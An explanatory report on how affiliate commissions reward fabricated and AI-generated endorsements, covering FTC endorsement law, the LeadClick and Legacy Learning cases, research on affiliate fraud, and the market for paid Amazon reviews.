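# Affiliate commissions and AI-generated endorsements: nine cases and which controls work

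## How affiliate commissions work and why they reward invented endorsements

Affiliate marketing is a form of advertising in which a merchant pays outsiders, called affiliates, for the customers they send. Affiliates range from hobby bloggers and video creators to sizeable firms. Their payment, called a commission, is either a fixed sum or a share of the price. They put referral links, which contain a code that shows who sent the customer, in articles, video descriptions and social media posts. Many merchants also use an affiliate network, an intermediary that recruits affiliates, tracks their referrals and passes on their pay. Many video creators have become affiliates. Sun, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Trust to Transactions*, link affiliate marketing's appeal on YouTube to the platform's shifting rules on advertising money, which leave creators looking for steadier income.

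Much affiliate advertising takes the form of a personal recommendation, such as a blogger's ranking of coffee makers or a video in which a woman says a cream cleared her skin. A recommendation can earn a commission even if it is false and the person making it never used the product. Affiliates invented recommendations long before generative AI (software that produces text, images, voices and video on request), but the software has made them almost free to produce. An affiliate can now also generate the reviewer, creating a synthetic endorser, which is a person in an endorsement who does not exist. Regulators, platforms and merchants can respond with legal liability, fines, detection, labels on AI content, mandatory disclosure of commissions, or a refusal to pay. Which of these can work depends on what an affiliate stands to gain and lose from one invented endorsement, and that depends on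 how affiliates are paid.

### From referral link to payout

Suppose a viewer watches a clip about a blender, follows the link below it and buys the blender for $100. The merchant runs its programme through Awin, an affiliate network with more than a million affiliates. The link contains an ID number that Awin gave the affiliate at sign-up and another number that identifies the merchant. *How are transactions tracked and correctly allocated to Publishers?* explains how Awin tracks the sale. The click routes the viewer's browser through the merchant's domain, which stores a cookie (a small text file) with the affiliate's ID and the time of the click. After the viewer pays, a script on the order confirmation page reads the cookie and sends the order value, the product details and the affiliate's ID to the merchant's and Awin's servers. Some viewers refuse cookies and some browsers block them,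 so merchants can also have their own server report the sale directly to Awin's. Awin rates this method as more reliable in *Understanding affiliate tracking* (2026).

At this point the affiliate has not been paid. Under the procedure in Awin's *Understanding commission validation*, the commission appears as pending, and the merchant has a fixed period to approve, correct or decline it. The merchant should check whether the customer cancelled or returned the order, whether the payment went through, and whether the commission fits the programme's terms. If the merchant does nothing, the system approves the commission when the period ends. Awin advises merchants to set the period to their returns window plus seven days, which is 37 days for a shop with 30-day returns. The approved sum goes out in the next payment cycle, and after that the merchant cannot get it back.

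In the example on Awin's *Pricing & Plans* page, a $100 sale with a 6% commission earns the affiliate $6 and Awin, on its cheapest plan, $3.50. The merchant keeps $90.50, less a monthly subscription. All three earn from the sale, so none of them loses anything right away if the clip was fabricated.

Amazon runs its affiliate program itself, without a network. Under the April 2026 version of its *Associates Program Policies*, a click on an affiliate's link opens a session of up to 24 hours, which closes early if the customer places an order or follows another affiliate's link. A product added to the cart during that session still counts if the customer orders it within 89 days of the click. Amazon pays about 60 days after the end of the month, so an affiliate who refers a sale on June 1 waits until late August. The affiliate loses the commission if the order is returned, refunded or cancelled,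 or if the affiliate breaches Amazon's terms, which bar misleading claims about products.

Other platforms also delay paying commissions. Merchants who sell through YouTube can keep a commission pending for 30 to 50 days, according to Google's *About commission eligibility*. On TikTok Shop, the store inside the TikTok app, customers have 30 days from delivery to ask for a refund, according to PPC Land's *TikTok Shop forces sellers to answer disputes in 24 hours*.

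Merchants adopted these delays to avoid paying for sales that fall through, but the delays also happen to block some commissions from false endorsements. If the blender in the clip crushes ice and the real one cannot, the buyer will notice within a week and return it, and the affiliate earns nothing. This only works if the buyer notices before the refund window closes, and almost any window will close before a buyer can judge a supplement that promises thicker hair in three months. And Awin's reasons for declining a commission mostly concern the order, such as a return, a stock problem or signs of fraud in the transaction. A merchant that objects to invented reviewers has to prohibit them in its terms and then check the clips.

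### Paying per sale, per sign-up or per clip

Affiliates are usually paid a commission on each sale. Amazon pays between 1% and 10% of the price in most categories, 25% in its Haul store and nothing on gift cards, according to its *Associates Program Standard Commission Income Statement*. On TikTok Shop, sellers set the rate, from 1% to 80% of each order, according to TikTok's *About open collaborations in Seller Center*. The gap is widest for health products, where false claims do the most damage. Amazon pays 1% on health and personal care, while *TikTok Shop Creator Affiliate*, a guide from the marketing agency Advertise Purple, puts the typical range for health and wellness on TikTok Shop at 10% to 18%. On a $40 bottle of pills, an affiliate would earn 40 cents from Amazon and $4 to $7.20 from TikTok Shop.

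Paying affiliates per sale rewards whatever gets a viewer to buy a product and keep it. It also reduces the merchant's financial risk. A company that buys a television ad pays before it knows whether anyone will respond, so it has reason to study the ad. A company with affiliates pays only after a sale, so it risks little money by admitting thousands of affiliates it has never met.

Some programs pay affiliates for sign-ups, which are easier to get than sales. Amazon pays a fixed $3 when a referred customer starts a free trial of Prime, its subscription service, and $15 when a business opens an Amazon Business account. The customer need not spend anything, so a false claim only has to be believed until the form is filled in, and no product return can expose it later. Amazon's policies exclude registrations by bots or with invalid email addresses, but a real customer who signs up because of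 an invented endorser passes those checks.

TikTok lets sellers pay creators a flat fee or a commission. *About target collaborations in Seller Center* explains that a flat fee pays for a video, and the creator receives the money once the seller or the platform has approved it. With commission, the seller pays only when a sale happens, and the creator does not need to submit the video for review. The flat fee rewards creators for pleasing whoever approves the video. A seller may like a false claim, but somebody watches the video before the creator is paid, and the creator cannot collect on clips that nobody ordered. Under commission, as the creator-marketing company Elev8 points out, the creator carries all of the risk that nothing sells. That risk used to discourage mass production, because every failed clip cost money to make.

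### What counts as an endorsement, and what US law asks of one

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, explains how it applies the law to endorsements in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually known as the Endorsement Guides. The guides define an endorsement as any advertising message that people are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. A commercial that shows a famous golfer hitting a brand of ball is an endorsement even if the golfer never speaks. An announcer who reads out a drug company's claims, without claiming any experience of the drug, is not an endorser. By the same reasoning, a clip in which an AI presenter lists a blender's features is probably just an advertisement, but it becomes an endorsement if the presenter claims to have made smoothies with the blender every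 morning for a year.

Consumer reviews and testimonials are narrower categories. A consumer review is a customer's evaluation, real or purported, posted where a site collects such evaluations, like the ratings under a product listing. A testimonial is a promotional message presented as a customer's or celebrity's own opinion or experience. According to FTC staff, a review that a business has paid for is also a testimonial.

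A material connection is a tie between endorser and seller that could change how much people trust the endorsement. In one FTC example, a coffee lover independently reviews coffee makers on a blog and earns a share of each sale through affiliate links. The blogger has to disclose the commissions because knowing about them might change how readers weigh the reviews.

The underlying law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the Guides, an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience, anyone an advertisement presents as a user must have used the product, and the audience must be told of any material connection it would not expect. Merchants are responsible for misleading endorsements and should instruct their endorsers, monitor them and act on breaches. Endorsers are responsible for claims that they know or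 should know are deceptive, as are advertising agencies, review brokers and "other similar intermediaries", a list that does not name affiliate networks. In 2023 the FTC changed its definition so that an endorser "could be or appear to be" a person, group or institution. In its notice adopting the change, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the FTC explained that the wording covers virtual influencers, writers of fake reviews and non-existent entities that purport to endorse. An invented customer is therefore an endorser who can never comply, even if the commission is disclosed, because someone who does not exist has no honest opinion and has used nothing.

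The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of Section 5 and are not binding by themselves. A first breach of Section 5 typically leads only to an order to stop and sometimes to refunds for consumers, as the lawyer John Di Giacomo explains in *Is Fake-Persona Affiliate Marketing Illegal or Unethical?* The Consumer Review Rule, a binding ban on fake reviews and testimonials, strengthened the sanctions in October 2024. Under the rule, courts can impose up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025).

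### The profit on one fabricated endorsement

An affiliate who is thinking of inventing an endorsement can estimate the outcome with one line of arithmetic:

**profit = views × click rate × purchase rate × commission − production cost − (chance of being caught × loss if caught)**

The click rate is the share of viewers who follow the referral link, and the purchase rate is the share of those who then buy and keep the product. The formula doesn't include whether the endorsement is true, so truth matters to the affiliate only because false claims can lead to returns, which lower the purchase rate, and carry a risk of being caught.

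In an illustrative example, a clip gets 10,000 views, 1% of viewers click, and 2% of those 100 visitors buy. At $10 of commission each, the two sales bring in $20, regardless of who or what made the clip.

| | Human-made clip | AI clip |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 10,000 views | $20 | $20 |
| Production cost | $150 | $2 |
| Profit before any risk of being caught | −$130 | $18 |
| Views needed to break even | 75,000 | 1,000 |

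The example's estimate of $20 from 10,000 views is in the right region and perhaps a little low. Its conversion rates look cautious. Elev8or's *Free Calculator. 2026 TikTok Shop Rates* gives click rates of 2% to 4% for product demonstrations and under 1% for passive lifestyle clips, and purchase rates of 2% to 5%. Its typical figure is one order per 1,500 views, compared with one per 5,000 in the example. The $10 commission is somewhat generous for cheap goods. Advertise Purple, crediting the research firm Momentum Works, reports an average US commission of 13.02% on TikTok Shop, and at that rate $10 corresponds to an order of about $77. Elev8or uses a $35 order at 15%, which pays $5.25. At one order per 1,500 views, that comes to about $35 from 10,000 views.

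The commission rates cited here come from companies that sell services to TikTok merchants and creators, and are best treated as approximate. Syncly's *TikTok Shop Affiliate ROI in 2026* cites a range of 10% to 15% for offers open to every creator and 18% to 25% or more for creators the seller invites, but cautions that the range comes from a single uncorroborated blog.

The production costs of $150 and $2 are assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. The AI clip makes money if it costs less than $20 to produce. At $2, it would break even if viewers found it so unconvincing that it sold only a tenth as much. The human-made clip would also have to cost less than $20 to make money, which leaves little to pay a presenter.

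An honest human endorsement takes even more money and time, since somebody has to obtain the product, use it long enough to form an opinion, and risk not liking it. TikTok lets sellers send free samples, which saves the endorser the price of the product but not the time. AI can also produce cheap, honest advertising, such as a clip in the merchant's own name that lists real features, but a personal recommendation seems to sell better. Di Giacomo argues that when a merchant secretly runs a fictional gardener persona, consumers take the gardener's praise as independent and find it more persuasive than the same praise from the merchant.

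Fabricating endorsements stops being profitable when the chance of being caught exceeds the profit divided by the loss. If being caught costs the affiliate only the $20 commission, that threshold is $18 ÷ $20, or 90%. A platform that catches half of all fabricated clips, which would be an impressive rate, still leaves the affiliate with an average profit of $8. Lower production costs raise the threshold, from 50% at $10 per clip to 99% at 20 cents. Only detection before payout counts, because a network like Awin cannot recover a commission once it has paid it.

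If being caught costs $53,088, fabricating a clip stops being profitable once the chance of being caught exceeds $18 ÷ $53,088, which is 0.034%, or about one clip in 2,950. In theory, that is a far stronger deterrent than any clawback. But $53,088 is a maximum, and to collect it the FTC has to find the affiliate and prove the case, and the affiliate has to have the money. If one fabricated clip in 10,000 led to the full penalty, the expected cost would be $5.31 per clip and the affiliate would still make almost $13.

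Cutting commissions across the board does not help either, because it first drives out the people with real expenses. Shopifreaks' *Amazon slashed affiliate commission rates by up to 50%* (May 2026) relayed a report in the trade magazine Adweek that some publishers' Amazon rates had fallen from as much as 10% to 4% or 5%. If the commission in the example were halved, the AI clip would still earn $8, while the human-made clip would need 150,000 views to cover its cost.

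### Why hundreds of cheap clips beat one good one

With $150 an affiliate can pay for one human-made clip or 75 AI clips. If every clip drew 10,000 views, the 75 would earn $1,350 in total. In practice, views vary much more. SellerApp, which sells services to online merchants, describes a 22-second video of someone restocking a fridge that drew 1.3 million views in six days and produced 4,860 orders, one for every 267 views. The creator had 78,000 followers. This is a vendor's anecdote, chosen because the result was spectacular, but when a few clips succeed and most fail, affiliates have more to gain from making many clips.

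In a second example, the conversion rates and the $10 commission stay the same, but one AI clip in a hundred reaches a million views and earns $2,000, while the others reach 500 views and earn $1 each. The human-made clip is much better and has a 10% chance of reaching a million views. It earns about $51 on average after costs, but nine times out of ten the affiliate loses $149. The 75 AI clips earn about $1,424 on average after costs, and the chance that at least one of them is a hit is 53%. The skilled producer is ten times likelier to succeed with each attempt but earns far less on average, because the other affiliate has 75 attempts.

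Volume also lets the affiliate learn what sells. Amazon may issue extra tracking codes on request so that an affiliate can compare how different links perform. An affiliate with 75 variants can give each presenter, opening line or health claim its own code, see within days which one brings in orders, and base the next batch on it. This process can favor false claims even if nobody sets out to deceive, because affiliates reuse the claims that bring in orders, and a claim that doesn't have to match the product has an advantage over one that does. Higher commissions speed the process up. In another SellerApp anecdote, a beauty brand raised its rate from 12% to 25% for a group of 30 creators, and their output rose from one or two videos each to an average of 4.6 over 21 days.

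How posting more clips affects an affiliate's risk depends on what the affiliate loses when one is detected. If the platform removes that clip and withholds only its commission, the other 74 keep earning, and the threshold at which the chance of detection wipes out a clip's expected profit stays at 90%. If the platform withholds everything in the account, each added clip puts the commission on all the others at risk. Suppose an account has 100 clips, each costing $2 and each with $20 in pending commission, and one detection forfeits the whole $2,000. A 2.3% chance of detection per clip is then enough to wipe out the expected profit, because the chance that all 100 escape falls to about one in ten. An affiliate who posts each clip from a separate account raises the threshold back to 90%.

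## Affiliates posing as news sites: FTC v. LeadClick

In 2010 and 2011, some affiliates built web pages that looked like news sites, on which an invented reporter described testing a diet product that worked. The affiliates also made up the test and the readers who praised the product in the comments, and they earned a commission on customers who followed the link. LeanSpa sold the products, and an affiliate network called LeadClick Media recruited the affiliates. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out when a network is liable for its affiliates' deception and held LeadClick liable. According to the FTC, no appeals court had held the operator of an affiliate network liable before.

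### What LeanSpa paid, and who received it

LeanSpa sold purported weight-loss and colon-cleanse products online and attracted customers with a free trial. It hired LeadClick in September 2010 and typically paid $35 to $45 for each person who followed an affiliate's link and enrolled in the trial. LeadClick owed the affiliate 80% to 90% of that, or $28 to $40.50 per enrolment, and kept the rest.

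That is a lot for a sign-up, considering that Amazon pays $3 for a free trial of Prime. LeanSpa could afford it because its trial was not really free. According to the FTC's complaint, customers expected to pay only for shipping and handling, but many ended up paying $79.99 for the trial, and then for monthly shipments that were hard to cancel. The FTC alleged that LeanSpa and its owner, Boris Mizhen, made more than $25 million from US consumers. The affiliate earned the commission at enrolment, before a customer could find out about the product or the charges.

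LeadClick billed LeanSpa $22 million in about a year, or about 490,000 to 630,000 enrolments at $35 to $45 each. LeanSpa was chronically late in paying and in the end paid only $11.9 million. LeadClick kept paying its affiliates because networks then customarily paid affiliates before the merchant paid them. If the affiliates received their 80% to 90% of everything billed, they would have taken in $17.6 million to $19.8 million, and LeadClick would have lost at least $5.7 million on the account. This is only an estimate, but the affiliates probably did much better out of LeanSpa than the network did.

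### What LeadClick's staff knew and did

LeadClick ran its affiliate business with eight to ten employees, and by 2011 LeanSpa accounted for about 85% of that division's sales. An FTC investigator searched the network's traffic records for every identifiable affiliate site that had sent at least 1,000 consumers to LeanSpa. All 24 were fake news sites.

LeadClick's staff almost certainly knew that affiliates were posing as news sites. One employee wrote a "scouting report" of affiliates for the LeanSpa account that listed only sites with names such as Health8News.net and BreakingNewsat6.com. Another told an affiliate that "News Style landers are totally fine", referring to the pages visitors reach after clicking an ad. LeadClick's standard contract required affiliates to submit their pages for approval, so the company could have rejected any of them.

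LeadClick employees also helped affiliates make the pages more effective. After a state sued another network for false advertising, one affiliate considered removing the reporter's photograph, and a LeadClick employee advised him to keep it and add the word "advertorial". The same employee later told him to stop mentioning acai berries and write about a secret formula instead, because pages without acai were bringing in far more enrolments. A colleague thought a weight loss of 10 to 12 pounds in four weeks would look more realistic than a larger one. LeadClick also bought banner space on genuine news sites and sometimes resold it to affiliates, so a reader could click directly from a real news site to a fake one.

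The acai advice came from the same kind of trial and error that an affiliate with 75 AI clips can now do alone. Affiliates in 2010 didn't need AI because a photograph, an article and some invented comments cost very little, and one page could receive any number of visitors. Advertising to bring in those visitors probably cost more, but a successful TikTok clip doesn't need it.

### When a network is liable

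On appeal, LeadClick did not dispute that its affiliates had deceived people. It argued that a company is liable under Section 5 only for deceptive content that it created or that the law attributes to it, and that the affiliates had created all the deceptive content in the case.

The Second Circuit started from the ordinary test for deception, which requires the FTC to show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and that is material, meaning that it matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. The court then looked at two earlier appeals cases in which someone other than the defendant had lied. In one, a check-processing company was liable for creating and delivering checks that its customers had drawn on other people's accounts. In the other, a company that sold trade association memberships was liable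 even though independent telemarketers had made the false claims.

The court borrowed a test that other courts had used to decide when an individual is liable for a corporation's deception. Under this test, a defendant is liable if it knows about the deception and either participates in it directly or has the authority to control it.

LeadClick's better argument was that the FTC Act doesn't prohibit aiding and abetting, so the FTC cannot make helping a deceiver illegal by calling the helper a participant. The Act doesn't mention aiding and abetting, and in 1994 the Supreme Court had refused to read it into a securities law that didn't mention it either. The court in LeadClick's case left open whether the Act covers aiding and abetting. It held LeadClick liable for its own acts, which included recruiting, paying and managing the affiliates, suggesting edits and buying banner space. It added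 that a company that knows of a deception, has the power to stop it and lets it continue is itself engaging in a deceptive practice.

LeadClick met every part of the test, so the court never had to decide a case on knowledge and control alone. That basis for liability matters most today, because almost any network can reject an affiliate, but few will leave a record of editing deceptive pages. It still requires knowledge. The court wrote that a network's manager has a responsibility to ensure that its affiliates' advertisements are not deceptive, but it was writing about a company whose staff had seen the pages. A network with a million affiliates can plausibly say that it has not seen most of their pages, and this becomes more plausible the less it checks.

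### Why Section 230 did not protect LeadClick

LeadClick also claimed immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the US law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. To qualify, a defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", the claim must be based on information that someone else provided, and the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

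LeadClick said it was an interactive computer service under Section 230 because its tracking server routed customers from the affiliates' pages to LeanSpa. The Second Circuit doubted this, since customers never saw the server or benefited from it, and its only purpose was to count referrals. The court did not settle the point because LeadClick failed the other two conditions for immunity. LeadClick had helped develop the deceptive content, for example by proposing a more believable weight-loss claim, so the information did not come only from somebody else. The FTC was also suing LeadClick for its own conduct, not as the publisher of its affiliates' words.

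In *Does the FTC Get a Free Pass From Section 230?*, law professor Eric Goldman warned that the ruling might let consumer protection agencies bring cases without facing a Section 230 defense. His worry has some basis, because the court's list of LeadClick's "own" conduct included allowing affiliates to publish deceptive statements when it could have stopped them. Websites that host other people's posts do that all the time, and Section 230 exists mainly to protect them. The finding that LeadClick helped write the content is stronger, but it could not apply to a network that only tracks clicks and sends out payments.

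### Legacy Learning Systems and the duty to monitor

Five years before the LeadClick ruling, the FTC pursued a merchant for failing to check on its affiliates. Legacy Learning Systems, a Nashville company, sold guitar lessons on DVD and paid affiliates 20% to 45% of the price of each course they sold. The trade magazine Electronic Retailer (2011) reported that one affiliate's review called the course "the undisputed No. 1 training product" for learning the guitar, and that another appeared on a page described as "The Independent Reviews Site". According to the FTC, such endorsements generated more than $5 million in sales, which at Legacy's rates would have earned the affiliates at least $1 million.

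The case was about paid salespeople posing as ordinary customers or independent reviewers, not about a bad product. Mondaq's *Online Marketer Will Pay FTC $250,000 for Misleading Product Reviews by Affiliates* noted that nobody seemed to think the DVDs were poor and that the sample endorsements did not sound phony or exaggerated. *FTC Online Endorsement Guidelines Strike Again*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reproduces the disclosure wording that Legacy suggested to its affiliates. The wording admitted that the site received compensation from the companies it reviewed, but it also promised thorough testing and independent opinions. Legacy had no program for checking whether affiliates used it. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011) described the company's failing as the lack of a reasonable monitoring program.

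Legacy settled for $250,000 without admitting the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2011), every six months it must identify the 50 affiliates that bring in the most revenue, and at least once a month it must review all of their websites. Each month it must also review the sites of 50 other affiliates chosen at random. It must do these checks unannounced and without revealing who is looking. If Legacy reasonably concludes that an affiliate has posed as an independent user or hidden its commission, it must expel the affiliate and stop paying it at once. New affiliates must sign a statement that they will comply, and Legacy must warn them that they will forfeit everything they have earned or are owed if they don't. The order runs until at least June 2031. A member of the public objected that the monthly reports would take up too much of the agency's time, and the FTC (2011)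 replied that the reports were necessary and would not be a burden.

This is a sensible design for a merchant with a few hundred affiliates. False endorsements earn commissions only when they lead to sales, so the worst ones are likely to come from the top 50 affiliates. The random checks cover a much smaller share of affiliates as a program grows. An affiliate outside the top 50 has a 48% chance of being checked at least once a year in a program with 1,000 affiliates, but only a 6% chance in a program with 10,000. The threat of forfeiting a whole account partly makes up for this.

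The checks also catch some lies more easily than others. A reviewer can tell from the page whether an affiliate mentions the commission or calls itself independent, but not whether the affiliate has ever played the guitar.

### Who polices affiliates better

Merchants can outsource this policing. In *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing*, Edelman and Brandi (2015) compared programs run by the merchant's own staff, by outside specialists, and by the affiliate network. Their data covered all 4,523 merchants on the three largest US networks in early 2012. For 62% of the merchants, they could infer who ran the program from the contact address the merchant gave affiliates.

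Researchers measured cheating by having software open web pages in ordinary browsers on virtual computers, more than two million times, and record when an affiliate claimed a commission it had not earned. They looked for four practices, two of which break the networks' rules outright. In "cookie stuffing", a page plants an affiliate's tracking cookie on the computer of a visitor who never clicked a referral link. Adware detects when a user is already visiting a merchant and reroutes the visit through an affiliate's link. Some managers tolerate the other two, which are gray areas. In "typosquatting", an affiliate registers a misspelling of the merchant's web address and collects commissions on customers who mistype it. Loyalty software promises users rebates and claims commissions on purchases they were going to make anyway. The software found 18,264 instances of these practices, aimed at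 2,446 merchants.

| Who runs the program | What they can see | How they earn | Cheating, compared with in-house staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant's own staff | Data the network chooses to share | Mostly salary | (baseline) |
| Outside specialists | Data from several merchants | Flat fee or a percentage | Less cookie stuffing, otherwise no clear difference |
| Affiliate network | Data and logs from all its merchants | Percentage of commissions | Less adware, more typosquatting |

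Edelman and Brandi explain the pattern by information and incentives. When everyone agrees that a practice is forbidden, the hard part is finding it, and a network sees far more than any single merchant. In a gray area, the hard part is that a program's manager may not want to stop it. Suppose a network and a specialist each charge 20% of commissions to manage a program, and the network charges another 30% for tracking. Every extra dollar of undeserved commission then earns the network 50 cents and the specialist 20 cents, while a salaried employee gains little or nothing. A network that declares an affiliate a cheat may also have to expel it from every other merchant's program and lose those fees too.

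The evidence for the gray-area half is stronger. Network-managed programs had more gray-area cheating with or without controls for how much merchants paid per click. Their advantage on clear violations was only marginally significant, and it lost significance with all the controls. The networks also differed greatly. In *Measuring and Managing Online Affiliate Fraud*, Edelman and Brandi point out that merchants on Google's network, which has since closed, suffered less than half as much adware and cookie stuffing as those on its rival LinkShare. So a network can keep affiliate fraud fairly low if it chooses to.

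The study also supports the Legacy order's secret checks and its focus on top earners. eBay's highest-paid affiliate in 2006 and 2007, Shawn Hogan, collected more than $15 million from the company and later pleaded guilty over cookie stuffing. According to the indictment, he avoided planting cookies on computers in the areas where he believed investigators for eBay and its network worked.

None of the four tricks is a false endorsement, which limits how far the findings apply to LeanSpa. Cookie stuffing takes money from the merchant, so the merchant's own employees have a strong reason to stop it. A fake news site brings the merchant customers it would not otherwise have had, so in-house staff gain from the deception just as the network does. When LeanSpa noticed affiliates pairing its diet product with another company's on their fake news pages, it asked for its own second product to go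 there instead. In-house management probably does little against invented endorsements unless something else, such as the threat of a lawsuit, gives the merchant a reason to stop them.

### Whom the FTC can reach

The defendants in the LeanSpa case were the merchant and its sister companies, Mizhen and his wife, LeadClick, LeadClick's parent company CoreLogic, and one of LeadClick's former officers. None of the affiliates who ran the 24 sites was sued in that case. The FTC did sue affiliates in other cases around this time, and Electronic Retailer described lawsuits "up and down the affiliate marketing chain", but many affiliates never heard from the agency. Mondaq suggested that the FTC pursued Legacy rather than its affiliates for convenience, since Legacy was one company and its affiliates numbered in the dozens or even hundreds.

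MTLR's *Can the FTC Protect Us From Fake News?*, a commentary from a technology law journal, argued that the organizers of such networks are more likely than individual affiliates to have assets a court can reach, and that shutting down a network achieves much more than shutting down one fake site. The second point seems right, but the first did not hold up well in this case. LeadClick had stopped operating in September 2011, five years before the appeal ruling, owing about $8 million each to CoreLogic and a sister company. The trial court had ordered LeadClick to give up the $11.9 million it received from LeanSpa, a kind of order the FTC can no longer obtain so directly, and had ordered CoreLogic to hand over $4.1 million of that. The appeals court reversed the order against CoreLogic, which had advanced LeadClick about $13 million for its bills and was entitled to repayment. After settling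 with LeanSpa, the FTC returned more than $3.7 million to the merchant's customers, at most 15% of what the agency said they had lost.

The FTC still uses the same theory against merchants. In June 2026 it sued the supplement company Amare Global in a California federal court (Curley, 2026, *FTC Sues Supplement Co. Over Mental Health, Income Claims*). Amare's "brand partners" earn commissions by promoting its products on social media. Because Amare is a multilevel marketing company, its sellers also recruit other sellers, so the parallel with an affiliate program is close but not exact. The FTC alleges that Amare misled parents and other customers by claiming that its supplements could treat depression, anxiety and ADHD. According to *Happy Juice, Unhappy FTC*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the complaint says that Amare and its officers knew about the partners' false claims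 but featured those partners instead of freezing their commissions, disabling their credentials or suspending them. An FTC investigator had posed as a prospective partner to find this out.

Under LeadClick, a company is liable if it knew about the deception and had the power to stop it but did not. In the present case, the FTC lists withholding commissions first among the things the company should have done. No court has ruled on these allegations, so they show that the FTC still relies on the doctrine, not that a court in 2026 accepts it. They also concern a merchant, so the liability of a network that stays ignorant is as unclear as it was in 2016. Some supplement sellers now disown the affiliates who advertise for them, and under the LeadClick test such a seller would do best to know as little as possible. Legacy's settlement points the other way, since the offense there was failing to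 look, but a settlement does not bind anyone else.

National Law Review (2026) reported that ten days after the Amare lawsuit, the FTC asked a court to hold Amare, its former chief science officer Shawn Talbott and two others in contempt, because an earlier order banned Talbott and those working with him from making unsubstantiated health claims. Orders like that one and Legacy's give the FTC a quicker way to punish the next violation, but only against people it has already caught or those who work with them.

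The rule that endorsers must disclose their ties to the seller also still applies. Frankfurt Kurnit drew that conclusion from the FTC's 2026 case against Publishing.com, a seller of self-publishing courses, which ended with a $1.5 million order. The firm told advertisers to check whether they had disclosed every connection to their endorsers and reviewers, including incentives built into their own policies.

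The FTC can also act against individual promoters. In April 2026 the FTC (2026) announced an action against Wellington, a high-level seller who had spent a decade at TLC, a multilevel marketer of nutrition and skincare products. It alleged that she had recruited people with misleading promises of large incomes, including a post offering to help 1,000 families make "5-7 figures" within a year. She had posted this under her own name on Facebook, whereas the people behind BreakingNewsat6.com had used an invented reporter to promote their claims.

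## The market for bought reviews on Amazon

The affiliates who promoted LeanSpa's products could make up satisfied customers. That is harder on Amazon, which labels a review "Verified Purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there. Many independent companies that sell on Amazon therefore pay real customers to buy a product and give it five stars. Researchers studied this trade closely around 2020, when people still wrote the reviews because AI could not yet write them well and cheaply.

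### From order to refund

For *The Fault in the Stars*, Oak and Shafiq (2021) posed as shoppers in Facebook groups that trade in Amazon reviews. They obtained lists of about 1,600 products from eight agents, the middlemen who find reviewers for sellers, and surveyed 38 agents and 36 reviewers. The agents lived in Pakistan and Bangladesh and worked for sellers in China, while the reviewers lived in the US, the UK and Canada.

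An agent shows a shopper a photograph of a product, often with the brand blurred out. The shopper finds it on Amazon by searching for keywords, pays the full price and sends the agent a screenshot of the order. Ten to fifteen days after delivery, the shopper posts a five-star review, ideally a long one with photographs. Once Amazon has published it, the shopper sends another screenshot, and the seller refunds the price through PayPal and pays the agent.

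Agents earn $4 or $5 per review, averaging $4.42, and the top few each month get a bonus. Their other income averaged about $100 a month, so 23 reviews a month would double it. All 36 agents had at least a bachelor's degree, and 32 said they knew they were breaking Amazon's rules. Reviewers keep the product or resell it, and one who resold products at about 75% of the price made more than $300 in a month.

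Unlike an affiliate's commission, the payments to the agent and the reviewer don't depend on sales, so the seller carries the risk that a review brings in no customers. The payments are closer to the flat fee that a TikTok seller can pay for a video, except that the reviewer has to satisfy Amazon as well as the seller and gets no refund until the review is live.

Paid reviewers try to look like ordinary customers. Agents tell them to browse similar products first, avoid using coupons and gift cards, and give some other products one or two stars. Eleven reviewers admitted to posting bad reviews of products they had bought with their own money, even when the products were good, which hurts honest sellers.

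### What one review costs the seller

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, worked out when such a deal pays off for the seller, and He (2023), in *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation*, reprints the study with its sums. A seller who buys a review gives away the product, refunds the sales tax, covers a PayPal fee and still owes Amazon its selling fee, which is usually 8% or 15% of the price. The review pays for itself if it brings in enough ordinary sales:

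**break-even sales = cost of one bought review ÷ profit on one ordinary sale**

The study compares two products that both sell for $25, one of them more cheaply made.

| | Cheaply made product | Better-made product |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Sales tax, PayPal fee and Amazon's 8% fee | $4.37 | $4.37 |
| Cost of one bought review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on one ordinary sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
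| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

The maker of the worse product has much more to gain from a bought review. The calculation leaves out the agent's fee of $4.42, but including it only raises the first figure from 2.4 sales to about 3. It also leaves out the extra cash that sellers offered reviewers for about 15% of the products in the study, which averaged $6.24.

Hardly any of this money pays for writing. The seller of the cheaply made product would still have spent $19.37 if software had written the review for free.

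### What happened to 1,500 products

Sherry He and co-authors counted about 23 active Facebook groups for buying reviews on an average day between March and October 2020. The groups averaged about 16,000 members and 568 new review requests a day, though many sellers and reviewers probably belonged to several groups. From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked about 1,500 products more or less at random from such groups and found them on Amazon. The researchers recorded when each seller's requests began and ended, and tracked the product's reviews, prices and sales rank (Amazon's ordering of products by how fast they sell).

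Most of these products already had good ratings when their sellers were first seen recruiting reviewers. They averaged 4.4 stars, with a median of 45 reviews, and only 94 were in their first month on Amazon. The median campaign lasted six days.

In the weeks after recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. The increase in ratings faded within two to four weeks, but the products moved up in Amazon's search results and kept their higher positions for much longer.

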